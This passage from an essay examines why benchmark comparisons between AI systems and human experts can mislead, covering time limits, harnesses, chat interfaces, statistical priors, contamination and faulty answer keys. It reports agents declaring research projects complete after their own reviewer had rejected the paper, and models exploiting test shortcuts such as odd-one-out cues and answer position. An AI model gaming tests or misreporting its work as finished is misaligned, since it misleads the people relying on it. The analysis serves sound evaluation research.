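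The journal publishes new cases regularly, and Microsoft ran MAI-DxO on one of them the day it appeared. With the journal's cooperation, researchers could test physicians and the AI on cases before publication, so that both could search the web without finding the published answers. Physicians could also use any books and consult any colleagues they liked.

### Time

*VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of long research tasks on the web, shows how much a time limit can change a human score. It treats people as nearly perfect at the tasks when they have enough time, because human experts wrote all the answers. But when people had 12 minutes per task, roughly what several of the AI systems needed, nobody completed a task, so an AI system could have outscored them by completing just one.

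RE-Bench, published in 2024, is the best-known example of AI scoring higher when time is short and experts scoring higher when there is more of it. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, gave experts and AI agents the same seven research problems in machine learning. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line.) With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. Those agents are long out of date, so the times at which experts overtook them are a poor guide to current systems.

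Newer agents show the same pattern. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares agents with human contestants in programming contests that last for days, using Elo scores, which rise when a competitor beats others. The two agents made their largest gains early and then levelled off, while the people kept improving and the top ten eventually overtook both. Across seven contests, each doubling of the time brought people a larger gain than the one before. Repeated independent attempts would not produce such a curve, so the people were probably learning from feedback on their earlier work. However, only one of the comparisons puts people and agents on the same timeline, and the top ten contestants are a much higher standard than a typical professional.

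A short time limit can also lower an AI system's score. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write data for improving other models, normally allows 45 minutes. Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with that limit and 0.541 on the same tasks with 180 minutes. Comparing its 45-minute score with experts would have underestimated the model by a factor of almost three.

Even between AI models, the comparison depends on the time limit. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of 26 long engineering tasks, tested six models at limits from 1/128 to half of the full time for each task. OpenAI's Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by five to seven points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. Each doubling of the time added about five points for OpenAI's models throughout, but for the Claude models the gain rose from about two points at the shortest limits to about ten at the longest.

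Even when people and AI are given the same amount of time, they may not both use it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research projects by AI agents, both of which used less than half of their budget for calls to AI models. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. A human researcher would probably have kept going. Another agent ruled out six approaches in the first fourteen hours, then never changed course in the remaining 110. On a different benchmark, PostTrainBench, the testers told GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. This shows more of what the model can do, but a customer would have to notice that the agent had stopped early and tell it to continue.

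### Attempts and money

A fixed amount of time can be spent on one long attempt or several short ones. On every OWE-Bench task, two shorter runs at best matched one run twice as long, even when the agent could keep the better result. But adding attempts to a full-length run can improve results, as it did with MAI-DxO's parallel panels. A fair comparison gives both sides the same number of attempts or states how many each had.

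Giving people and AI equal time can produce a very different test from giving them equal money. In TasteVal, the experiment-design benchmark described earlier, equal spending would have allowed Claude Opus 5.5 about 32 attempts for each human attempt. Comparing them on those terms would be a strange way to measure scientific judgment, but it is close to the choice facing a research manager with a fixed budget.

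The cost of using MAI-DxO is mostly the cost of the tests it orders, since running the model costs about 15 cents per case. King and Nori announced that MAI-DxO is both more accurate and cheaper than physicians. This is true of the version that scored 79.9%, but the version behind the headline score of 85.5% cost more than twice as much per case as the physicians did.

### Doctors in a chat window

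In Google's studies of AMIE, a language model trained for medical conversation, the interface may have affected the results more than time or money did. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu et al., 2024) compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians in 149 scenarios, with actors playing the patients. All consultations took place by text chat and lasted up to 20 minutes, and the actors did not know whether they were talking to AMIE or a physician. Specialist doctors rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 24 of 26.

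Physicians are more used to taking a patient's history in person, by telephone or by video than by text, which they mostly use for small matters such as repeat prescriptions. The physicians in the study practised in two pilot sessions, while AMIE's training had included thousands of simulated consultations in an online chat. Typing also removed tone of voice and facial expression, which physicians use to learn about patients and to reassure them. AMIE wrote much longer replies, which Tu and colleagues suggest may have looked like a sign of more time and care. AMIE's lead in empathy therefore shows that it is better at empathetic writing, but is weak evidence about how patients would feel in a consulting room.

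The diagnostic result is more robust. Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' consultations and asked it for diagnoses. It did about as well with these as with its own conversations, and better than the physicians who had conducted them. The physicians had evidently obtained the necessary information despite the unfamiliar medium but made less use of it. However, an AI graded this comparison, and the experiment can't rule out that typing to a patient left physicians with less attention for thinking about the case. AMIE also listed ten possible diseases while the physicians listed 5.4 on average, which gave it more chances to include the right one. But *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that AMIE's first choice was also right more often, 78% of the time versus 66% for the physicians, in the version of the study that *Nature* published in 2025.

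Google's later studies with actors also used text chat, and *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tried AMIE by text with real patients. One of the studies with actors, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), gave the humans an even less familiar task. A version of AMIE interviewed the patient but had to leave individual medical advice to a supervising physician, and two groups of clinicians worked under the same restriction. AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for primary care physicians.

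Google's researchers had designed this restriction to make an AI system safe. Physicians learn to link their questions to a diagnosis as they go and to tell the patient what they think. They received no training in holding back, and they broke the rule more often than AMIE or the other clinicians did. The researchers acknowledge that the set-up may favour AI systems, which follow written instructions well without practice. Oddly, physicians also did worse than the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who had less medical training. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants had more years of experience, but experience made no significant difference within their group, so the restriction is a plausible cause. The result shows that AMIE suits this division of labour, but not that it is a better diagnostician than a physician who works normally.

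### Performance and competence

Tu and colleagues gave the physicians' transcripts to AMIE to test whether an obstacle in the task had caused the gap. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that every comparison between people and machines needs this kind of check. He distinguishes competence, which is what a person or system knows or can do in principle, from performance, which is what they do in a particular situation. Poor eyesight, clumsy hands or an awkward response format can make performance fall short of competence.

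Firestone takes his examples from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they expect things to fall and merely lack control of their hands. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but that might only be because of their vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim. He learned some words but never mastered the grammar, so the difference in language ability looks real.

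He recommends three ways to make a comparison fairer:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture can make an image-recognition system mistake a cat for a dog, while people notice nothing. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the system, the changes needed to fool it became visible, and they fooled people too when the picture appeared only briefly.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some systems label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People who had to choose from the system's own list of labels agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
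- **Give each side a version of the task that suits it.** People recognise an object in a small fragment of a picture until the fragment shrinks past a certain size, and then they suddenly fail. Machines seemed to decline gradually, but they showed the same sudden drop when researchers used fragments selected for machines.

Firestone wrote mainly about machine failures, which he thought people were too quick to treat as proof of a deep difference between machines and humans. Later work on language models supports him. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites research by Hu and Frank showing that incidental demands of a task can hide what a model is able to do. By the same reasoning, having to work in a chat window can hide what physicians are able to do.

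The distinction between ability and performance can become an excuse, since the losing side can always blame the conditions. It helps only when someone removes the suspected obstacle and tests again. It matters less for practical decisions. A patient does not benefit from knowledge that a doctor has but can't apply in a 12-minute appointment, or from an ability that a model shows only after an expert has spent a week on its prompt.

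### Conditions that hold the AI back

Weak prompting is the most common way these comparisons put AI at a disadvantage. The effect of Martínez's instructions on GPT-4's bar exam score is a mild example. In Microsoft's study, replacing a minimal prompt with MAI-DxO's structure raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies. Testing only the minimal prompt would have understated what most of these models could do.

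An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 both in its own harness and in Codex, which OpenAI built for its models. GPT-5.5 scored at most 11.9% in the benchmark's harness and 33.3% in Codex. Claude Opus 5's best scores were 55.7% in the benchmark's harness and 59.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code, where it used about twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes).

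Models lost some points for reasons unrelated to their skill at the task. The benchmark's harness splits the work between a coordinating agent and a coding agent that sees only the coordinator's written instructions. In about 10% of builds, the coordinator failed to pass on the exact name of a data field, so the finished program could not read the files it received. On the contract review task, the affected builds averaged 0.18 out of 1, while the others averaged 0.44. A human programmer would have seen the specification directly. The strongest models never made this mistake, so a poor harness affects weaker models most.

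### A matched comparison in AppSci-Bench

AppSci-Bench also contains one of the more careful attempts to give people and AI the same conditions on a substantial piece of work. Each of its seven tasks is to build an AI agent that a business could use, for example to check suppliers' invoices or handle airline bookings. The builder has to interview a simulated customer, who reveals details only when asked, then explore the company's data and write the software. The benchmark scores the finished agent on new cases.

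Two people attempted each task, and neither had written it. They had the same customer and development data as Claude Opus 4.8 and were scored the same way, but they had a soft limit of four hours, while Claude had a limit of three. Srivastava and colleagues compared the people's results with the average of three successful builds by Claude.

| Task | Human attempts | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
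| Summarising customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Reviewing contracts for compliance | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions from sales data | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer service | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |

The human attempts averaged 0.58 across the tasks, and the model averaged 0.54. The better of the two people beat the model on six tasks, but the model beat the human average on three. This is roughly a draw, since only two people attempted each task and their scores differed widely.

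The people were allowed to use Claude Code with Opus 4.8, the same model they were competing against. The draw is therefore between a person with Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 alone, and the comparison measures what the person added. Part of what people added seems to be better questions. They obtained 83% of the customer's requirements and kept returning to the customer as they worked, usually with more than 20 messages in total. Opus 4.8 obtained 59% and tended to ask everything before it started building. Its median build time across the benchmark was about 13 minutes, so it left most of its three hours unused. Opus 5, the strongest model in the benchmark, obtained 65% of the requirements but was not part of the human comparison.

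### Choosing conditions to fit the claim

Equal restrictions are the right choice for measuring raw ability, so Microsoft's ban on search is defensible. The study supports the claim that MAI-DxO, working from a written case, diagnoses difficult illnesses far more accurately than a generalist working alone from memory. Even under equal restrictions, both sides should practise with the interface beforehand, and researchers should report scores at several time limits, since the choice of limit can determine which side wins. If they suspect that some condition caused the gap, they should change that condition and rerun the test.

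A claim that AI could replace a professional needs normal working conditions on both sides, even if the rules then differ. The physician should have reference works, colleagues, the option to refer, and a patient to examine. The AI should have search, a good harness and as many attempts as its price allows. Each side's costs should include the tests it orders and any time that people spend supervising it. Under these standards, the Microsoft study says little about replacement, because its physicians worked in a way that no hospital would ask of them. (It also used [unusually rare and difficult cases](#), which the next section takes up.)

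Many professionals now also work with the same models that researchers test them against, so testing experts without AI is becoming less realistic. To judge whether AI could replace professionals, it is more useful to compare the AI alone with a professional who uses it, as AppSci-Bench does. If the AI alone does as well, the professional adds nothing measurable to that task. That is a much stronger finding than the AI beating someone who works from memory. In AppSci-Bench, both people who worked with Opus 4.8 did better on invoices and contracts than the model alone, but the benchmark is too small to settle the question even for its own seven tasks.

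## Which questions are asked and whether they reward statistical priors

Whether experts or an AI system score higher can depend on which questions are asked, even when both work under identical conditions. Many professional questions have a typical answer. For example, most people with a runny nose and a mild sore throat have a cold. A statistical prior is an expectation of which answer is likely, formed before looking at the details of the case. Language models learn an enormous number of priors because their training consists largely of predicting which words come next. These priors help a model more on benchmarks where the typical answer is more often correct.

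### How the mix of questions decides the winner

A rule that always gives the typical answer gets every typical item right and every exception wrong. An expert who examines each case might get 80% of the typical items and 70% of the exceptions right. If a share *p* of the items is typical, the rule scores *p* and the expert scores 0.8*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*), or 0.7 + 0.1*p*.

| Share of typical items | Rule | Expert |
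|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 79% |
| about 78% | 78% | 78% |
| 60% | 60% | 76% |

The ranking reverses where *p* = 0.7 + 0.1*p*, at about 78%. The rule and the expert's ability are the same in every row, so the choice of items determines whether the rule or the expert scores higher. The people who chose the items may not have known how many exceptions the set contained.

The expert may be the better choice even though the rule wins by 90 to 79. In 100 such cases, the rule makes 10 errors, all of them missed exceptions. The expert makes 21 errors, but only three are missed exceptions and the other 18 are on typical cases. If missing an exception does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as an error on a typical case, the expert does less harm overall. Separate scores for typical cases and exceptions would show this difference, which a single accuracy figure hides.

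Real models are far more capable than this rule, so the practical problem is finding how much of a score comes from priors. One method is to remove something the question is supposed to require and see how much of the score remains.

### Answering without the question

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer options, without the questions, for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in 285 subjects). Every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 picked the right option for 55.7% of the ARC questions, where random guessing would give about 25%.

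On ARC and MMLU, the models did much better when they could also read the question, so the options alone don't account for their full scores. The SuperGPQA result is more worrying because three of the models, including GPT-5 Mini, scored about as well without the question as with it when they answered immediately. When they reasoned first, they scored clearly higher with the question.

Some of the models' methods were plainly shortcuts, which use patterns in the items to get right answers without the skill being tested. One item asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction and offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, the correct answer, on the grounds that the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

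Other methods looked more like skill. The models often guessed the missing question and then answered it. In the cases Balepur and colleagues examined by hand, this guess matched the real ARC question 83% of the time when the model's answer was right and 9% when it was wrong. Shallow cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. This evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not show how they chose their answers, and the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen some questions in training. Still, it suggests that a high score without the question does not by itself prove that a benchmark is broken.

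Multiple-choice scores also depend on whether a model sees the options before it reasons. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Large models tended to score significantly higher when they could reason after seeing the options than when they had to write their own answers. When models reasoned only before seeing the options, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their performance elsewhere. Benchmark makers could easily withhold the options until after the reasoning stage, for people as well as models. Human candidates also eliminate implausible options, so showing the options first inflates a model's lead only if the model gains more from them than the experts do.

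### Medical images that the model never saw

Medical questions with pictures allow a sharper test, because a model without the picture should often be unable to answer. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from questions published by the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal. Each question pairs one or more images with a short vignette, a written summary of a case prepared for a test. The researchers also picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, and then altered the options. GPT-5's results were typical of the leading 2025 models:

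| Questions | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA, 1,141 questions | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| NEJM, 743 questions | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| NEJM, 175 that require the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| The same 175, options reordered | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| The same 175, all four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

The small drop on JAMA is unsurprising because the vignettes contain symptoms and history, and clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged most JAMA questions solvable from the text. A high JAMA score is therefore evidence of how well a model reads case descriptions, but only weak evidence of how well it reads scans.

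The 37.7% score on the questions that require an image is harder to excuse, since guessing would give 20%. However, the models were told to reply only with one of the options, so they were expected to guess. GPT-4o mostly declined to answer, which was the most sensible response to a missing image, and got the lowest score, 3.4%.

When the wrong options were replaced with irrelevant ones (last row of the table), GPT-5's score without the image fell to chance. If it had simply memorised the right answers, it should still have recognised them, so the original wrong options must have carried information that helped it guess. Question writers choose wrong options that resemble the right one, and a model may be able to use that resemblance to infer the answer.

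When the questions included the image, the same replacement raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%. The images and correct answers stayed the same, so the change in wrong options accounts for the whole increase. Any comparison with physicians on such questions therefore depends on how plausible the wrong options are and whether they mislead people and models equally.

The reordering result is weaker evidence. Gu and colleagues treat the drop of ten questions without images as a sign that models rely on the position of answers, but they attribute a rise of eight questions with images largely to chance. Other research is consistent with their interpretation. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) cites studies in which models were sensitive to the order of the options and even to a space at the end of the question.

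### Changing the right answer

A model that relies on familiar pairings of question and answer should do badly when the familiar answer is no longer correct. Researchers can test this by replacing the right option with "none of the other answers". A person who works out the diagnosis will see that it is missing and pick the new option, while a model that matches patterns tends to pick a familiar wrong one. But a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model is matching patterns, because exam questions usually ask for the best option listed, and a candidate may reasonably settle for the second-best diagnosis. People might lose points for the same reason, so the altered questions need their own human baseline.

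In a cleaner test using images, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct, leaving the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. These drops suggest that many of the original answers depended on something other than a careful reading of the image. However, both models still followed the new image about half the time, and the researchers acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read.

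Script concordance tests, which medical schools use to assess judgment under uncertainty, measure how people revise their expectations. The candidate reads a vignette and a possible diagnosis, then receives new information and says whether it makes the diagnosis more or less likely. A panel of experts answers the same questions, and the candidate earns credit according to how many of them gave the same answer. If 12 of 20 panellists say "less likely" and six say "unchanged", the usual scoring gives one point for the first answer and half a point for the second. The candidate has to judge how far the new information should change the likelihood of the diagnosis, so knowing which diagnosis is most common is not enough.

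*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists a benchmark of 750 such questions from ten international datasets. The paper warns that a system with near-perfect scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions may still perform poorly on this benchmark. It gives no scores to support the warning, which is therefore a reason to run the test rather than evidence against any particular model. The format also can't show that a model is better than the experts, because it counts any disagreement with the panel as an error.

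### BrainBench

In some tests, it is hard to say whether a prior is a shortcut or a form of expertise. The best example is BrainBench, which tests the ability to predict the results of neuroscience experiments. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 *Journal of Neuroscience* abstracts from 2023. Neuroscientists on the team wrote a second version of each abstract that kept the background and methods but changed the result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases". The task is to pick the original.

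The human participants chose between the two versions in an online study. The models never stated an answer. Instead, the researchers calculated each version's perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*t*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | all earlier tokens))

Here *t* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave each token based on the tokens before it. A model that gave every token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

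Fifteen models averaged 81.4% and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, with chance at 50%. The neuroscientists had ten years' experience on average, though the group included students. The human average rose only to 66.2% when limited to answers for which participants' self-rated expertise was in the top fifth.

Perplexity measures how natural a text is, and someone had edited one text in every pair. The models might therefore have detected the editing instead of predicting the result. Luo and colleagues ran several controls against this and other explanations:

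- **The altered sentence alone.** The models did much worse without the rest of the abstract, so an awkward word in the edited sentence can't explain most of their success.
- **Mixed-up abstracts.** The models also did worse when the researchers swapped in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield. General neuroscience vocabulary helped only partly.
- **Memorisation.** The researchers compared each text's perplexity with how well a standard compression program could shrink it. A text that is hard to compress but unsurprising to a model has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, and the BrainBench abstracts did not.
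- **Publication date.** The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online as drafts.

These controls deal well with memorised articles and clumsy edits, but a model could still identify the correct result by how well it fits the opening of the abstract. Scientists write an abstract when they already know the result, and they choose background that leads up to it. A scientist who is planning an experiment has no such opening to read. The neuroscientists in the study saw the same text as the models, so the comparison is fair, but it supports a claim about matching results to finished abstracts more strongly than a claim about forecasting experiments.

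The editing also affects how hard the items are for people. In *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026), which used the same method, 16 abstracts were hard to alter without experts easily spotting the change. In BrainBench, the size of the models' lead over the neuroscientists depended on who did the editing, and it was smaller on 100 further items that GPT-4 had altered. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* used these items because it combined human and machine answers, which required the two sides to be closer in performance.

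The strongest evidence about what BrainBench rewards comes from tiny models. Luo and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 design, only on neuroscience publications from before 2023. The smallest scored 63%, matching the neuroscientists, and the largest scored 72%. Models this small could not plan an experiment or hold a useful conversation about one, so matching the experts on BrainBench evidently requires few of a neuroscientist's other abilities.

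In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), two of whom helped create BrainBench, trained the same small models on neuroscience articles with every character in reverse order and tested them on reversed abstracts. These models did as well as models trained on the normal text, and the largest again beat the experts. The items that were hard for the models also differed from those that were hard for people. Item difficulty had a correlation of 0.69 between models but only 0.09 between models and people. The researchers conclude that these systems are general pattern learners and that their success is not evidence of human-like language processing. They also reject the opposite view, that the models merely parrot their training data.

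The abstracts were new to the models, so whatever regularities they had learned between methods and results held for at least one more year of published neuroscience. But the models' lead over experts does not extend to every test of scientific prediction. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models and experts to predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. The models scored between 14% and 26%, and the experts scored about 20%. The experts could also judge which outcomes they were able to predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. The two benchmarks differ in fields, formats and the models tested, so it is unclear which difference removed the lead.

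### Questions already in the training data

A model that has memorised an answer can get the question right without using a statistical prior or skill. When a model does well on an old public benchmark, the first suspicion is therefore contamination, which means that test items or their answers were in its training data.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) looked for contamination in MMLU. A web search flagged 13.8% of the questions as contaminated, including two-thirds of those in the worst-affected subject. When the researchers reworded questions, six models lost an average of 7.0 points overall and 19.8 points in both law and ethics. This is good evidence that some of the models' marks depend on familiar wording, but weaker evidence of how many come from memorisation, because a reworded question can be harder even for someone who never saw the original. Testing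 people on both versions would help to separate memorisation from added difficulty.

Preventing contamination works better than detecting it. Benchmark makers can use material newer than the models, as BrainBench did, or unpublished problems, as First Proof did in mathematics. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 56 medical benchmarks for language models and found widespread contamination risks that the benchmarks' makers had done nothing to reduce.

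Developers can also use contamination to dismiss results they don't like. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski describes a study that ranked general-purpose models above OpenEvidence's specialist medical AI tool. The company argued that the general models had already seen the benchmark's questions and answers. A year earlier, it had announced that its own system scored 100% on the American medical licensing exam. The objection may still be right, but it should apply to good results as well as bad ones.

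### Enriched samples in mammography

Researchers sometimes have a good reason to test on an unrepresentative mix of cases. Breast cancer is rare among women who attend screening. If six in every 1,000 have it, 500 ordinary mammograms would include about three cancers, too few to compare how well radiologists and an AI system find them. Reader studies, in which both interpret the same images, therefore often use enriched samples, to which researchers have added more cancer cases.

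Some scores depend on how common cancer is in the sample, so enrichment changes what they mean. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined nine studies and estimated that AI working alone detects 73.3% of cancers and correctly clears 92.4% of healthy women. In a sample where half the women have cancer, about 91% of the system's alarms would be correct. In ordinary screening, with six cancers per 1,000 women, the same system would raise about 80 alarms per 1,000 women, and only four or five would be correct. A rule that declares everyone healthy would never find a cancer, but it would be right in 50% of cases in the enriched sample and 99.4% in ordinary screening.

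Measures that consider women with and without cancer separately avoid this problem in principle. One is the AUC, the probability that a system rates a random mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a random one without. An enriched sample can still distort the AUC if the added cancers are unusually obvious or subtle.

Ciurescu and colleagues checked whether enriched samples had inflated the AI's results. Across 14 studies and about 1.2 million examinations, the average AUC was 0.89. Studies with enriched samples did not differ detectably from studies that took women in the order they arrived (*p* = 0.94). This is evidence against inflation, but it isn't decisive. Results varied so much between studies that the expected AUC for a new one ranged from 0.73 to 0.96, and a moderate effect of enrichment could easily go undetected amid that variation.

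In MASAI, a randomised trial in a real screening programme, radiologists with AI support detected 29% more cancers than radiologists following the standard procedure (95% interval 9% to 51%), with 44% less reading work. Pooling MASAI with two other prospective trials gives a smaller, uncertain gain of 13% (interval from a 17% loss to a 55% gain). The promise of the early reader studies largely held up in these trials for AI as an aid to radiologists, but Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support replacing radiologists.

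Microsoft's diagnosis study used cases from medical journals, which tend to publish cases because they are unusual. This is an extreme form of enrichment, so the study could not show how often the system would suspect a rare disease in a patient with a common one.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

Item selection can also work against AI. Humanity's First Exam, a Google benchmark from November 2026, has 544 short questions meant to be easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In the paper of the same name, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) say they kept a question only if at least one of five leading models failed it at least once in four tries. Four people then answered each remaining question without a calculator or other tools, and the researchers kept only the questions that at least three of them got right.

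The first filter removed questions that the models always answered correctly, and the second removed many that people found hard. Of the two, only the second helped raise the human score, from 80.3% on the 315 candidate questions to 90.8% on the 136 that passed all the checks. Before applying the second filter, the researchers wrote four variants of each candidate question, again keeping only those that at least one model had failed. The final benchmark uses three of the four. The models used in the filtering therefore scored low partly because the researchers had selected questions that at least one of them failed.

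Newer models overcame most of this handicap within months. The five best of the 18 models tested scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, while people scored 90.8%, even though the questions were chosen to be easy for people and hard for AI. The comparison is not exact, because people answered only the original questions, not the variants, but the models did about equally well on both.

The benchmark's main measure is consistency. A model has to answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. Kelly and colleagues estimate the chance of this from six tries per version. If *c* of the six tries are correct, the chance that four drawn at random are all correct is C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. This is 1 for six correct tries but one third for five, so one wrong answer in 24 tries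 cuts a model's score for the four versions from 100% to 33%. The five best models averaged 86% on this measure.

The researchers did not measure people's consistency, so we can't conclude that people are more reliable. If a person had a 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly and the errors were independent, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be about 21%. The same calculation for the top five models gives about 60%, well below their actual 86%, because their failures are concentrated on certain questions. People's failures might be too, so their true figure could be far above 21%. The 86% figure shows that a single-try score overstates how often a model will keep getting an easy task right, which matters to anyone who wants to automate the task.

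Kelly and colleagues also found that, in the full set of candidate questions, people did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions and best on pictures, while the order for models was the reverse. Here too, changing the mix of questions would change the result. In 8% of the models' wrong answers, the model relied on a statistical prior, answering a familiar version of the question and missing the changed detail, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition was different.

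Choosing items that models fail has another side effect, which is that it collects defective questions. Kelly and colleagues had to drop 115 of the 251 groups that had passed the human test, because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers, unfaithful variants or problems with automatic grading. (Similarly, some of the 107 medical questions that all twelve models missed in *From Small to Large* (2026) may have faulty answer keys.)

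A damaging headline can also be based on very few cases. In 2026 a study led to reports that ChatGPT Health underestimated the severity of 52% of emergencies. Kucharski quotes a member of OpenAI's health team, who said the errors came from only two clinical scenarios, and about 85% came from just one. The study had also prevented the system from asking follow-up questions. OpenAI has an interest in this argument, but a group at Macquarie University independently concluded that the error rate depended heavily on the test's format.

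### When a prior is knowledge

Experts also rely on priors, which medical training deliberately teaches. Gu and colleagues describe a model that diagnoses pneumonia because a productive cough and fever often accompany it in the training data, and they call this shortcut learning. But physicians rightly use the same association, because it holds among patients as well as in exam questions. A radiologist who didn't know how common breast cancer is would be worse at the job. It would be a double standard to dismiss such knowledge as a trick in a model when we call it experience in a doctor.

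The kitchen item is different because, outside exams, right answers don't tend to be the odd one out in a list of four. A system that learned to look for the odd one out has learned something about exam writers. Traces left by editing pose the same problem. *Tampered ML* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to tell sound machine-learning studies from altered ones, warns that future models trained on it could learn such traces instead of learning to judge research methods.

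A prior that reflects knowledge about the field still holds among cases that nobody selected or edited for a test, while a shortcut rewarded by the benchmark does not. Researchers can check which one a system relies on by scoring it on patients, contracts or experiments taken in the order they arrive and seeing whether its accuracy drops sharply. The comparison of enriched and ordinary samples in mammography is a check of this kind. For BrainBench, the equivalent would be to collect predictions from models and neuroscientists before the experiments are run.

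A prior that is right for most patients can be wrong for a particular one, so a claim of expertise also needs a test on exceptions. Researchers can write pairs of cases that differ only in the detail that changes the answer, and give credit only when both answers are right. The rule that always gives the typical answer would score 50% on the separate items and 0% on the pairs. The expert from the same example, with accuracies of 80% and 70% on the two kinds of case, would get about 56% of the pairs right if the errors were independent. Experts should take the paired test too, because they also miss exceptions.

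## How answers are scored and who judges them

Even when the questions and conditions are fair, the scoring can favour either the AI or the human experts. This is true whether researchers check each answer against a key, award points from a rubric (a list of criteria), ask people which of two unlabelled answers they prefer, or have a language model judge the answers.

### Wrong keys in Humanity's Last Exam

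Humanity's Last Exam is the best-documented case of a famous benchmark with faulty answers. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected its 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions from subject experts. They wrote in *Humanity's Last Exam* that high accuracy would demonstrate "expert-level performance" on closed-ended questions. Branford and Kraft (2026) quote this claim in *The Benchmark Trap* as an example of overselling.

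Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that leading models had failed, a rule that raised its share of defective questions. Suppose experts draft 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and models solve 90% of the other 950. The filter leaves 95 of those 950. It also leaves nearly all of the 50 faulty questions, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. About a third of the final set (50 of 145) then has a wrong official answer, compared with 5% of the drafts.

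In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The benchmark's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The benchmark's makers then ran their own check and put the figure at 18%.

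A larger audit came from Alibaba. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, combined expert review with repeated attempts by AI models. They confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. This does not mean that three-quarters of the keys were wrong, since many revisions changed only the explanation attached to an answer, which doesn't affect scores. To measure the effect on scores, they tested models before and after the corrections, using the questions without images:

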